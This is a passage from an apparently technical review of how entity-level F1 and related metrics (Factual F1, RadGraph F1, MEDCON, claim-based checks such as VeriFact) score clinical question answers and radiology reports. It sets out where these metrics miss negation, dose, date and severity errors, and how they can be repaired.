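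Low recall points to omissions and low precision points to additions, while a wrong drug lowers both. F1 alone doesn't show which error occurred. Answer D scores 0.67 because it omits the drug, but an answer that named both the drug and the bleed and then added two more diagnoses would also score 0.67. Anyone reporting entity-level F1 should give precision and recall separately.

### Additions and invented facts

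Suppose a candidate says that "apixaban was stopped because of a gastrointestinal bleed found at endoscopy", and the scorer counts procedures too. Endoscopy isn't in the reference, so precision is 0.67 and F1 is 0.8. These scores are the same whether the endoscopy is a true detail from the patient's record or the candidate invented it, so the only way to tell is to check the record.

Low precision is therefore a reason to check the added entities against the record, but it doesn't measure how often the model invents facts. Cahoon and colleagues, for example, found that most of the additions were true.

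Recall has a similar limit, because an entity missing from the answer counts as a false negative even if the question did not call for it and the clinician who wrote the reference happened to mention it.

### Errors in finding and coding entities

The programs that find and code entities make mistakes, which affect the score. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) gives examples of wrong codes from SNOMED CT, another large medical terminology. In "He admitted that he had lost 10 lbs", the word "admitted" was coded as a hospital admission. "Oral" in the name of a lansoprazole tablet was coded as the cavity of the mouth. The paper's own method scored 78%, or 84% when given the exact words to code.

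A wrong code looks like an addition or an omission if it appears in only one of the two answers, and like agreement if it appears in both.

Missed entities limit how high the score can go. The program that Sakib and colleagues used found only 61% of the entities. If such a program's misses in one text were unrelated to its misses in the other, even a perfect answer in different words would have a precision and recall of only about 0.61. Real misses are probably related, since a rare drug name is hard to recognise in either text, so the limit would be somewhat higher.

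### Choices that change the number

Whether two entities match depends on how the program compares them. Suppose the candidate says "upper gastrointestinal bleed" where the reference has "gastrointestinal bleed". The two match under a partial comparison, which accepts one phrase inside another, but not under an exact comparison of the words. Comparing UMLS codes also gives no match, because the more specific diagnosis has its own code, unless the program also accounts for one diagnosis being a kind of the other.

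Partial matching can accept terms that mean different things, such as "pulmonary hypertension" (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs) and "hypertension". Sakib and colleagues use a partial rule after removing differences in capitals, punctuation and common abbreviations. They don't match synonyms, but they list "difficulty breathing" as a match for "shortness of breath", citing "substring overlap", even though neither phrase contains the other. A rule like this makes scores hard to predict without running the code.

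A less strict option is to give partial credit for related concepts. Ben Abacha and colleagues tested a recall-based score called MIST, which finds UMLS concepts in both texts and compares their embeddings by cosine similarity. The embeddings come from the relations between concepts in UMLS, so they don't depend on which words often occur together in notes. But two blood thinners are also closely related in UMLS, so a score like this would presumably give some credit to an answer that names warfarin instead of apixaban.

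Entity-level F1 depends on which types of entity the scorer counts. For example, SNOMED CT lists patient discharge as a procedure. If the scorer includes procedures, the reference in the running example gains a third entity, and so does answer A, which also says "on discharge". Answer A's score then rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and answer D's falls from 0.67 to 0.5, so the answer with the wrong drug scores higher than the true but incomplete one.

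We can average F1 across answers or calculate it from pooled counts, and the results can differ. Suppose one reference names a single entity and the candidate matches it. Another reference names nine, and the candidate gives three of them and nothing else. The two F1 scores are 1.0 and 0.5, so the average is 0.75. If we pool the counts first, there are four true positives and six false negatives, and F1 is 0.57. Pooling gives more weight to answers with many entities, such as a summary of a patient's cardiac history, while averaging gives that summary the same weight as an answer that names one drug.

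A correct reference answer may contain no entities, as with "yes", "twice" or "the question is not answerable". Recall is then 0 divided by 0, so the scorer needs a convention. Suppose a fifth of the references have no entities and the average F1 on the others is 0.60. Leaving out the empty references gives an average of 0.60, and counting them as 0 gives 0.48. Counting them as 1 whenever the candidate also has no entities could give as much as 0.68, but a candidate that answers "no" when the reference is "yes" would then get full marks.

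Comparing the candidate with the record instead of the reference makes precision more useful, because it then measures the share of the answer's entities that appear somewhere in the patient's notes. This would expose a drug that she never took. But if she took warfarin years ago, answer A would have perfect precision, and such coincidental matches are common in a long record. Recall against the whole record is useless for most questions. If the notes name 2,000 different entities, an answer that gives exactly the two entities required has a recall of 0.001.

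A score called "F1" may not count entities. For example, the "BioClinical F1" in the long-record study by AlMannaa and colleagues is BERTScore with clinical embeddings.

### Factual F1

Several research groups have built versions of this score, mostly for chest x-ray reports, where the range of possible findings is small.

Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, studied the short summaries that radiologists write at the end of a report. They used CheXpert, a rule-based program that labels the status of 14 fixed observations in a report, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). In one of their examples, the radiologist wrote "pneumothorax is seen" and a candidate summary read "no pneumothorax is observed". This summary had a ROUGE-L score of 0.77, while a correct summary with different wording had a score of 0.44. CheXpert is designed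 to detect the contradiction because it labels whether each finding is present, not just whether it is mentioned.

To compute *Factual F1*, Zhang, Merck and colleagues take one observation at a time, collect the model's results for it over all test reports, and compute F1 for finding the positive cases. They then average these F1 scores over the observations. For a single summary, they use a simpler score, the share of observations with the same status in both texts, but they point out that it misleads over a whole test set. If a condition occurs in two reports out of 100, a model that always calls it absent is right 98% of the time, but it never finds the condition, so its F1 for that condition is 0.

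Retraining the same model from a different random start gave very different F1 scores for rare conditions, so the researchers dropped every observation that was positive in fewer than 3% of the validation reports. They also dropped two ambiguous observations, which left nine for one hospital and eight for the other. They counted "uncertain" as "present", so reporting a likely pneumonia as definite does not lower a summary's score.

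Factual F1 and ROUGE are related. On the Stanford reports, extra training that rewarded only a high ROUGE-L raised Factual F1 from 55.9 to 63.2. Rewarding agreement on the observations raised it to 65.9.

A fixed list of observations works for chest x-rays but not for open questions about a patient's record. Factual F1 couldn't score the running example because apixaban isn't one of its 14 observations.

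### Entity matching with a contradiction check

Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, replaced the fixed list with a general recogniser of clinical entities. Their first score, factENT, is the F1 for exact matches between the entities in two reports. It treats "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) as two entities, "pleural" and "effusion".

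In one example, the generated report says that a left-sided pleural effusion has grown, while the reference says "There is no left pleural effusion." The reports contradict each other, but the factENT score is still 33.3 out of 100 because they share the words "pleural" and "effusion" and no others. Training a model to maximise factENT can therefore teach it to mention disease too often.

The second score, factENTNLI, adds a check by a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each entity, the scorer uses BERTScore to find the sentence in the other report that is most similar to the one containing the entity. A matching entity counts only if the two sentences don't contradict each other. An entity without a match can still count if the other report's sentence implies the one it came from. In the example, the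 check rejects both "pleural" and "effusion".

The check depends on the inference model, which needed training on radiology reports. A model trained only on an existing set of clinical sentence pairs judged 53.3% of radiology pairs correctly. Adding about 6,000 rule-generated pairs to the training data raised this to only 77.8%.

The check also works on whole sentences. In answer C, it should detect that "was not stopped" contradicts the reference, but it would then reject the bleed along with the drug because both are in the same sentence.

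### RadGraph F1

*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) bases its scores on RadGraph, a set of 500 chest x-ray reports in which radiologists marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations. A language model trained on these reports turns a new report into a graph. Each entity is either a body part or an observation, and each observation is labelled definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. A relation links two entities when one observation suggests another, an observation is located at a body part, or one entity modifies another, as "small" modifies "effusion".

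RadGraph F1 has three versions. The most lenient requires the entity and its label to match, so "effusion, present" doesn't match "effusion, absent". The middle one also requires both entities to have some relation, or both to have none. The strictest requires the same type of relation to the same other entity.

Delbrouck and colleagues scored their models' reports with these versions and with the older measures. The table shows how much the score changes with the definition. All the scores are for the same set of reports, which one model wrote for 2,347 chest x-ray studies.

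| What has to match | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The status of five common findings | 62.2 |
| The entity (factENT) | 42.5 |
| The entity, with the inference check (factENTNLI) | 43.3 |
| The entity and its label (RadGraph) | 37.1 |
| The same, and whether it has a relation (RadGraph) | 34.7 |
| The same, and what the relation is (RadGraph) | 23.5 |

The metric in the first row is closely related to Factual F1, and its score falls to 56.0 when it covers all 14 findings instead of five. FactENTNLI scores slightly higher than factENT even though it adds a check, presumably because it also credits entities that the other report implies without naming.

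These reports could be 24% or 62% right, depending on the row. An entity-level F1 is comparable only with others from the same program and settings, and even then it means little unless the program suits the text. *DIYHealth Suite* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports RadGraph F1 for answers about managing one's health at home, including diet, sleep and which drug to take. RadGraph has no category for drugs, and its model was trained only on chest x-ray reports, so it's doubtful how much of those answers it can recognise.

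### MEDCON

MEDCON suits questions about a whole record better, because it isn't tied to one kind of scan. *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to score clinical notes that models write from conversations between doctors and patients. QuickUMLS finds strings in the model's note and the reference note that match names in UMLS, and MEDCON is the F1 between the two sets of concepts. It counts only anatomy, drugs and chemicals, devices, disorders, genes, phenomena and physiology. It doesn't count procedures, so an answer that leaves out an operation may not score any lower. It also doesn't record whether a concept is marked as present or absent.

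The paper compares the scores of language models and deliberately crude methods on 40 test visits. One of these methods reuses the note from a different visit whose conversation mentioned similar concepts. Another uses the whole transcript as the note.

| | ROUGE-L | MEDCON |
|---|---|---|
| Note from a different visit | 40.47 | 33.30 |
| Whole transcript | 30.61 | 55.65 |
| BART, trained on notes in this format | 48.62 | 48.23 |
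| GPT-4, not trained on them | 45.97 | 57.78 |

A note from a different visit is a good test of how high a wrong note can score. It scores only 5.5 points below GPT-4 on ROUGE-L, because clinical notes share so many headings and stock phrases. MEDCON separates the two much better, with a gap of 24 points, but the wrong note still scores 33 because many visits involve the same common concepts.

The transcript's score shows the opposite weakness. It is almost as high as GPT-4's on MEDCON, although nobody could use a transcript as a clinical note. The transcript contains most of the concepts that belong in the note, and repeating a concept doesn't lower the score because MEDCON compares sets. The transcript's recall is probably very high and its precision much lower, but the paper reports only F1.

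An earlier BART model, which wrote each note in one go, scored 43.38 for whole notes but 0.00 for the physical examination section. The scoring program looked for that section by its heading and found no such heading, so the set of concepts to compare was empty.

ACI-BENCH is still in use. *Medmarks* (2026), an open suite of medical benchmarks, scores notes with automatic metrics as ACI-BENCH does, and uses no LLM judge for that task.

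### Medical-term scores in SafeLLM

A recent study shows what precision and recall add when they appear separately. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, asked models questions about clinical guidelines, such as which blood tests to order for a kidney injury. Guidelines aren't patient records, but the answers have the same two risks of leaving something out and adding too much. To prevent invention, the researchers had models select text from the guideline instead of writing freely. They compared four methods:

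- **Copy:** the model copies out the sentences that answer the question.
- **Lines:** the model gives line numbers, and a program retrieves those lines.
- **Junior:** the model drafts an answer from memory, then looks for guideline sentences that support or correct it.
- **Safety:** the model picks the smallest set of sentences that answers the question safely.

MedCAT extracted the medical terms from each answer and from the reference. The table shows the results for one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 96 questions about acute care at a London hospital.

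| | Average words | ROUGE-L | Term precision | Term recall | Term F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 45 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Lines | 109 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Junior | 118 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Safety | 45 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Term F1 ranks the four methods in the same order as ROUGE-L, so it adds little by itself. This makes sense because the answers and the references both consist of text from the guidelines, so there are few synonyms to resolve. Recall ranks the methods differently, with Lines first and Safety last.

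Three clinicians then rated the Lines and Safety answers against the guidelines, without seeing the references. They found no major omissions in the Lines answers, but 16.7% of the Safety answers had one. Additions were more common in Lines (about 29%) than in Safety (13.5%). Both differences are what the recall and precision figures would suggest. Someone who looked only at F1 or ROUGE-L would have chosen Safety without knowing about the omissions. The clinicians did, however, rate 85.4% of the Safety answers very relevant, compared with 69.8% for Lines.

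These ratings cover only two of the methods, and the raters were study authors. They were unanimous about completeness on six of the 12 questions that all of them rated.

The Lines answers also show why an addition isn't the same as an invented fact. A program retrieved every line in them from the guideline, so the model couldn't have invented any text, yet term precision was only 0.56.

The published F1 of 0.65 for Lines is lower than the harmonic mean of 0.56 and 0.95, which is about 0.7, presumably because Ive and colleagues computed F1 for each answer and then averaged the scores.

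Their second set of questions, on cancer guidelines from a hospital trust in Somerset, suggests that the wording of the reference still matters a lot. The researchers built the London references from lines of the guideline, but clinicians wrote the Somerset ones in their own words. With the Copy method and the same model, term recall fell from 0.85 for London to 0.52 for Somerset, and term F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.44. Some of the drop may reflect worse answers, because the Somerset guidelines are about four times as long. But although MedCAT can give synonyms the same code, Ive and colleagues compared the extracted terms rather than the codes, so a correct answer could still lose marks for using the guideline's name for a drug when the clinician had used another.

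## Which clinical errors does entity-level F1 miss?

In the running example, the reference answer is "apixaban was stopped on discharge because of a gastrointestinal bleed", and answer C is the same sentence with "not" before "stopped". Answer C names the reference's two entities and no others, so its entity-level F1 is 1.0. BLEU-4 gave it 0.74 and ROUGE-L 0.95, so entity-level F1 does worst of the three here, giving the wrong answer the highest score.

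Entity-level F1 compares two lists of names, and an error that leaves the list unchanged doesn't lower the score.

### Different facts with the same entities

If the scorer counts drugs, diagnoses and findings, every wrong answer in this table has an F1 of 1.0.

| What differs | Reference answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion status | Her mother had breast cancer | She had breast cancer |
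| Relation | Metoprolol for atrial fibrillation, lisinopril for hypertension | Lisinopril for atrial fibrillation, metoprolol for hypertension |
| Dose and units | Levothyroxine 50 micrograms daily | Levothyroxine 50 milligrams daily |
| Date or admission | She had a stroke during her first admission | She had a stroke during her last admission |
| Cause | The fall caused the brain bleed | The brain bleed caused the fall |
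| Severity | Small pleural effusion | Large pleural effusion |

*Assertion status* is whether a text says an entity is present, absent, possible, past or about someone else. *ClinicalBench* uses seven labels: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, family history and historical. One of its examples is a note about a patient who denies chest pain, whose sister had a heart attack at 45, and who may get a statin if her lipids stay high. An answer saying she had chest pain, had a heart attack and takes a statin for high lipids would name the same entities, but only the high lipids would be correct.

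Reference answers can also contain this kind of mistake. In eight of the benchmark's 400 questions, the reference answer says the patient has a disease, such as colon cancer, that the notes list under family history.

Dates and doses matter most in a long record, where the same drug recurs at every admission. In the earlier furosemide example, the answer from the wrong admission gives a dose increase from 20 mg to 40 mg instead of from 40 mg to 80 mg. Its entity-level F1 is still 1.0 because it names the same entities as the reference, furosemide and fluid overload.

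Counting doses as entities helps a little, because the wrong answer then matches three of four entities and scores 0.75. The correct answer, "the team doubled her Lasix to 80 mg because she was retaining fluid", scores 0.86 if the program gives "retaining fluid" the same code as "fluid overload", and 0.57 if it doesn't. A plain list of doses also doesn't link each dose to its drug, so an answer that swapped two drugs' doses would still get full marks.

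### Equal penalties for unequal harm

Suppose a reference names ten entities, including a penicillin allergy and dry skin. An answer that leaves out the allergy matches the other nine, so its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95. An answer that leaves out the dry skin gets the same scores, even though omitting the allergy could kill the patient and omitting the dry skin hardly matters.

Averaging over many answers doesn't help. Two systems can have the same average recall when one drops allergies and the other drops minor findings.

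### Errors in reading the answers

The program that finds and codes the entities adds errors of its own. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, general-purpose models found entities in hospital discharge summaries and gave each one a SNOMED CT code. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest recall of these models, 55.3%, and a precision of 68.5%. About 11% of the codes it produced don't exist in the US edition of SNOMED CT. KIRI, a dictionary-based program that can't produce nonexistent codes, had a precision of 77.3% and a recall of 77.9%.

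The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's authors work for a company with a competing product and used a commercial program to re-annotate the test data. Newer models have also been released since.

Entity-recognition mistakes can hide errors as well as make correct answers look wrong. If the reference names one rare epilepsy drug, the candidate answer names another, and the program recognises neither, the wrong drug doesn't affect the score.

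In *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025), a language model with lookup tools and a group of human experts both tried to map 150 medical terms to standard concepts. Of the 142 terms that both mapped, the model chose a completely inappropriate concept for 8.5% and the experts for 24.6%. Newer tools may therefore reduce coding errors considerably, but this test supplied the terms, which makes coding easier than when they must first be found in running text. The experts' error rate also suggests that codes assigned by humans aren't a perfect standard.

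### True additions counted as errors

Even a perfect program would penalise true facts that the reference omits, and some studies build this penalty into their definitions. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of machine-written discharge instructions, defines a hallucination as clinical information that the reference text neither states nor implies, so a correct detail from the patient's record could count as one.

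The study looked for errors partly among texts with low ROUGE-L scores. This is a reasonable way to find bad outputs quickly, but it would miss answer C.

*DischargeSim* (2025), a benchmark of simulated conversations between doctors and patients at discharge, measures factual accuracy by the overlap of UMLS concepts. The name "factuality" is misleading because a summary could contradict the reference on every concept and still score 1.0, or lose points for including true information that the reference omits.

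### Agreement with experts and with clinical accuracy

The evidence is mixed on whether a score based on clinical entities follows clinical quality better than one based on wording, though one would still expect it to. Most of this evidence comes from radiology reports.

Miura and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between several scores and "clinical accuracy" in chest x-ray reports written by one of their models.

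| Score | Correlation with clinical accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.092 |
| BERTScore | 0.155 |
| Entity matching (factENT) | 0.196 |
| Entity matching with a contradiction check (factENTNLI) | 0.255 |

Both entity scores correlated with clinical accuracy better than the similarity scores did, but all the correlations were weak. Clinical accuracy here means that the program CheXbert gave the generated report and the reference the same labels for five findings: collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. No radiologist judged the reports. CheXbert labels whether each finding is present, so a score that checks for contradictions should correlate with its labels more strongly than one that only matches names.

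*RadEval* compared metric scores with radiologists' counts of significant errors in 624 machine-written reports, three for each of 208 imaging studies. A good metric's scores should fall as errors increase, so Kendall's tau between the scores and the counts should be clearly negative.

Across all the reports, RadGraph F1 (tau = −0.011), ROUGE (−0.038), BERTScore (−0.027) and BLEU (0.034) had no significant correlation with the errors. The F1 based on CheXbert's labels had a significant correlation in the wrong direction (0.074), meaning that reports with higher scores tended to have more errors. This may be because normal scans have no positive findings, which leaves F1 undefined. If the software counts an undefined F1 as 0, correct reports on these scans get the lowest score.

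RadGraph F1 also wasn't among the three best scores for reports on the same scan, which were GREEN (−0.195), BERTScore (−0.160) and BLEU (−0.153). GREEN uses a language model to find errors.

The results are more informative when separated by type of error. This table gives the score with the strongest correlation for each type, again comparing only reports on the same scan.

| Significant error | Best score | Tau | Significant? |
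|---|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | SRR-BERT | −0.512 | yes |
| False finding | GREEN | −0.082 | no |
| Wrong location | BERTScore | −0.068 | no |
| Wrong severity | RadEvalBERTScore | −0.033 | no |
| Missing change since an earlier scan | BLEU | −0.127 | no |

SRR-BERT labels a report for up to 55 findings and compares the labels with the reference's. CheXbert, which does the same for 14, was almost as good at detecting missing findings (−0.503). So comparing lists of findings works well for omissions, at least when the list covers the findings that matter. None of the three best scores correlated significantly with wrong location or wrong severity, as expected from the blind spots above, but these estimates are rough because there were fewer reports to compare.

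For questions about patients' notes, the closest evidence comes from Soni and Demner-Fushman, who also tested MEDCON. It followed the students' ranking on "answers the question" less closely than the top three scores, BERTScore, ROUGE-1 and AlignScore (a measure of factual consistency). That criterion gives credit for a direct answer even if it is wrong, so it doesn't fairly test what an entity score is mainly meant to measure. But the study provides no good evidence that replacing BERTScore with an entity score would improve a ranking of systems.

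### An average entity F1 of 6.2%

Low entity scores can also mislead. In Sakib and colleagues' test of public-health questions, entity F1 averaged 6.2%, which they attribute to "genuine model behavior, not extraction pipeline failure". They say the models wrote vague paraphrases and left out specific names and doses.

Some answers were vague. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.04 when asked for the symptoms of COVID-19. It mentioned "respiratory symptoms" and "flu-like symptoms", while the official page listed ten specific symptoms.

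Gemini's answer to the same question is harder to explain. According to the paper, it named all the symptoms, yet its F1 was only 0.08. If the reference contained just those ten entities and the answer matched them all, an F1 of 0.08 would require 230 false positives:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 10}{2 \times 10 + 230 + 0} = 0.08$$

That can't happen in an answer limited to 300 tokens. Either the reference contained many other entities, the program failed to match most of the symptoms, or the answer didn't name them all.

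Sakib and colleagues also put the complete reference text in the prompt. A model given the official wording should repeat many of its terms, but entity F1 stayed between 7.8% and 9.3%. They see this as a limit of the models' architecture. A simpler explanation is that the score can barely rise with this combination of references and matching rules.

Several features of the method would keep it low:

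- The program extracts terms broadly, so many of the entities that it counts aren't clinically important.
- It doesn't match synonyms or paraphrases.
- The references average 287 words and often cover more than the question asks. GPT-4's definition of hypertension was correct but had an F1 of 0.03, because the official page went on to other details.

The entities the extraction program missed can't explain a score this low, because a perfect answer could still get about 61% without them. Sakib and colleagues validated the extraction but not the matching step, and no clinician rated the answers.

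The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its discussion section gives an entity F1 below 3% without the reference text, and the reported gains from adding that text (164% to 285%) fit a starting score of about 2% to 3.5%, not 6.2%.

A simple control would be to score one health agency's page on a topic against another agency's page on the same topic. If two official pages had an F1 of about 10% with each other, we could conclude very little about the models from a score of 6.2%. Without such a control, we can't tell whether the answers are vague or the method gives nearly everything a low score.

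### A keyword scorer that ignores polarity

Ignoring assertion status can also make a system look much better than it is. *ClinicalBench* compares Claude Opus 4.6 on its own with the same model given facts that a retrieval system selected from the patient's record. Its automatic scorer looks for keywords instead of computing entity-level F1, but it also ignores assertion status.

For questions about uncertainty, family history and conditional plans, the scorer accepts any answer that contains a word typical of the category, such as "if" or "pending", without comparing it to the reference. For questions about current and past conditions, it searches for words such as "current" or "resolved" but doesn't check whether the answer affirms or denies the condition. "Not found in current records" therefore counts as correct when the reference is "currently active". These five categories make up 190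 of the 400 questions.

With this scorer, the retrieval system raised accuracy from 22.9% to 62.4% on 362 questions, a gain of 39.5 points. Physicians who graded answers to 50 of the questions found a smaller gain:

| Who graded the answers | Model alone | With retrieval | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword scorer, 362 questions | 22.9% | 62.4% | 39.5 |
| Two outside physicians, both judging the answer correct | 24.0% | 46.0% | 22.0 |
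| Majority of three physicians | 40.0% | 64.0% | 24.0 |

The third physician in the majority vote was the system's developer. One of the two outside physicians, a resident, saw hardly any difference (64% versus 66%).

The gap between 39.5 and 22 or 24 points isn't entirely due to the scorer, because the sets of questions differ. A cleaner comparison applies both methods to the same 800 answers, which came from a version of the system that was given each question's category. The gain was 46.8 points with the keyword scorer and 28.5 with an LLM judge.

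The scorer favoured the retrieval system because its answers tended to repeat the category in phrases like "Current state:", while the model alone often said it had insufficient information. The paper acknowledges this and treats the physicians' grades as the main evidence and the keyword result as a tool for reproducing the experiment.

The clearest example is a third system, which returned the stock message "No relevant knowledge graph edges found" for more than 98% of the questions. Its real accuracy was 0%, but the scorer counted the "No" in that message as a correct answer to nearly every question about negation. This gave the system a measured accuracy of 27.2%, higher than Claude's 21.8% on the same 400 questions.

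### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is to compare each entity together with its assertion status. The reference then contains "apixaban, stopped" and "gastrointestinal bleed, present", while answer C contains "apixaban, continuing" and "gastrointestinal bleed, present". Only the bleed matches, so answer C's F1 falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the same score as the answer with the wrong drug.

This requires a program that can identify the status correctly. A simple rule that looks for "not" near a drug name would wrongly mark apixaban as absent in "apixaban was not stopped". *ClinicalBench* used 122 patterns to assign its labels, and they systematically labeled "history of heart failure" as a resolved condition, when clinicians usually mean a chronic one. The mistake then went into the reference answers.

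The contradiction check in factENTNLI compares whole sentences, so it doesn't need fixed labels. When Miura and colleagues added plain entity matching as a training reward, recall of the five findings rose from 67.5% to 73.2% and precision stayed at 46.3%. When they added factENTNLI instead, precision rose to 50.3% but recall fell to 65.1%, so the model made fewer false claims but missed more findings.

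The check also takes more computing. For two reports of ten sentences each, the scorer may need 100 BERTScore comparisons to pair up the sentences before the inference model can run. It can also miss a change in certainty. In one example, the reference report contained the statement that mild oedema "cannot be excluded", but the model trained with the check generated a report that mild oedema was present. The difference is important, but the two statements don't strictly contradict each other.

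Relation matching compares linked pairs, such as "metoprolol treats atrial fibrillation". If an answer swaps the two drugs in the table's example, neither pair matches, and the score falls from 1.0 to 0. According to *RadEval*, the original RadGraph score measured the overlap of entities and relations separately and averaged the two, which could overstate agreement. Stricter matching fixes this but makes each extraction error lower the score more, because one missed entity also removes every relation that includes it. Relation matching also requires annotated relations for training, and a set made for chest x-rays won't include which drug treats which disease.

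Doses, dates and severity can be stored as attributes of an entity. The scorer then needs rules for when two attributes are equal, because 0.5 g is 500 mg and "twice daily" usually means the same as "every 12 hours". Dates are harder because copied text in a long record can repeat an old fact in a new note, so the scorer has to separate when something was true from when a clinician wrote it down. *ClinicalBench* stores both dates for each fact. *RadEval* includes a simpler score, Temporal Entity F1, which compares descriptions of change such as "worsening" and "stable". This works for comparing two scans, but it can't identify which admission an answer refers to.

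Weights can make dangerous errors count for more. Weighted recall is

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_{e \in M} w_e}{\sum_{e \in E} w_e}$$

where E is the set of entities in the reference, M is the set of those that the candidate matches, and w is the weight of each entity. In the example with ten entities, suppose the penicillin allergy has a weight of 10 and everything else has a weight of 1. Leaving out the allergy now gives a recall of 9/19, or 0.47, and leaving out the dry skin gives 18/19, or 0.95.

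The right weight for an error depends on the question. A penicillin allergy is crucial if the doctor is about to prescribe an antibiotic, but irrelevant if the question is when the patient last had a scan. *ClinicalBench* has a safety score that counts an error twice if it reports an absent condition as present and once otherwise, so a missed allergy counts the same as a missed minor finding. The paper calls the factor of two a reasonable default and leaves testing it to future work.

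Combining all these repairs compounds extraction errors. Suppose a program has to extract five details of each fact (the entity, its status, its relation, its dose and its date) and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it extracts all five correctly from both the reference and the candidate only 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), so a perfect answer would score roughly 0.6. The repaired score detects more kinds of error than plain entity-level F1, but more of its deductions come from the program's own mistakes.

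## Which checks should accompany or replace similarity scores?

Entity-level F1 compares names, so it doesn't check whether a drug is matched with the right dose, date and reason. Programs can restore these links one at a time, but each program adds errors. Another approach keeps the links together by rewriting an answer as short sentences and asking a language model whether another text supports each one. That text can be the reference answer, the patient's record or the passages the answer cites, and the choice determines which errors the check can find.

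### Claims checked against the reference

*DOCLENS* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early claim-based check for medical text. GPT-4 splits the reference and candidate texts into claims that each state one fact. GPT-4 or a smaller model then marks whether the other text supports each claim. *Claim recall* is the share of reference claims that the candidate supports, and *claim precision* is the share of candidate claims that the reference supports. Cahoon and colleagues reported the same measures for BRIE as fact recall and fact precision.

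In the running example, the reference splits into "apixaban was stopped on discharge" and "a gastrointestinal bleed was the reason for stopping apixaban". The correct paraphrase supports both claims, so its recall is 1. The answer with warfarin and the answer with "not" support neither, so they score 0. But these scores depend on how the model words the claims. If the second claim were just "she had a gastrointestinal bleed", both wrong answers would score 0.5.

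Xie and colleagues tested claim recall on notes that models wrote from doctor-patient conversations. To save effort, they used only pairs of notes that two scores ranked in opposite orders. Medical experts then judged how complete each note was. The table gives Spearman correlations with the experts' judgments for GPT-4's claim recall and for the score it was compared with. Each row covers a different set of notes, so the correlation for GPT-4's claim recall varies between rows.

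| Compared with | Exam section: other score | Exam section: GPT-4 | Assessment and plan: other score | Assessment and plan: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.33 | 0.79 | −0.39 | 0.73 |
| MEDCON recall | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Claim recall from TRUE, an inference model | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Claim recall from Mistral, a small open model | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

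The design favours claim recall because the experts did almost the same calculation. They received the reference's list of claims and estimated what percentage each note supported. The study also left out the pairs of notes on which the scores agreed, which were most of the pairs. So the results are good evidence that GPT-4 can check a list of claims much as a clinician would, but they don't show how much better claim recall is on ordinary cases. The experts judged only completeness, and Xie and colleagues did not test question answering.

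A weaker evaluator can accept claims that a note only partly supports, as Mistral did. For the reference claim that a heart murmur was unchanged, it accepted a note that mentioned the murmur but didn't compare it to an earlier visit. It also accepted "no tenderness" as support for "no masses or tenderness". The experts gave this note a recall of 33%, and Mistral gave it 100%.

### Claims checked against the record

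Comparing claims with the reference can't separate an invented fact from a true one that the reference lacks. That takes the patient's notes. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, automated this check in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into claims.
2. It splits the patient's notes into facts in the same way and stores them with their dates and note types.
3. For each claim, a search program retrieves the most relevant facts.
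4. The language model labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

In one example, a summary stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. According to the notes, they had intubated him for upcoming procedures, so VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported". Entity-level F1 would miss this error if the reference also mentioned the intubation and the shock.

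To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements about 100 patients from MIMIC-III, with three clinicians for each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined decision on up to 92.7% of statements, while the clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%.

VeriFact seems to be about as good as one clinician. Chung and colleagues suggest that it exceeds the average clinician, but they compare its agreement with the clinicians' majority decision to the clinicians' agreement with one another, and a majority decision is easier to match than one colleague's opinion. If every disagreement was two against one, the average clinician matched the majority on about 94% of statements. That figure slightly overstates the clinicians' agreement, because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority.

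The clinicians agreed much less about errors. For claims from model-written summaries that at least one clinician marked "not supported", agreement was 34.0%. When three raters split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, or 33%, so the clinicians were probably almost never unanimous about an error. Overall agreement was high because most claims were well supported, so a checker could also reach high agreement while missing many of the errors.

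This table shows how four faults in an answer affect the measures, assuming that the checker makes no mistakes. A dash means no change.

| Fault in the answer | Claim recall | Claim precision | Share of claims the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a fact from the reference | falls | – | – |
| Adds a true fact that the reference lacks | – | falls | – |
| Adds an invented fact | – | falls | falls |
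| Describes the wrong admission | falls | falls | – |

The last row describes a serious weakness for long records. In the furosemide example, the dose did rise from 20 mg to 40 mg in March, so the record supports the claim even though the question was about October. The check can detect this error only if each claim includes its date or admission.

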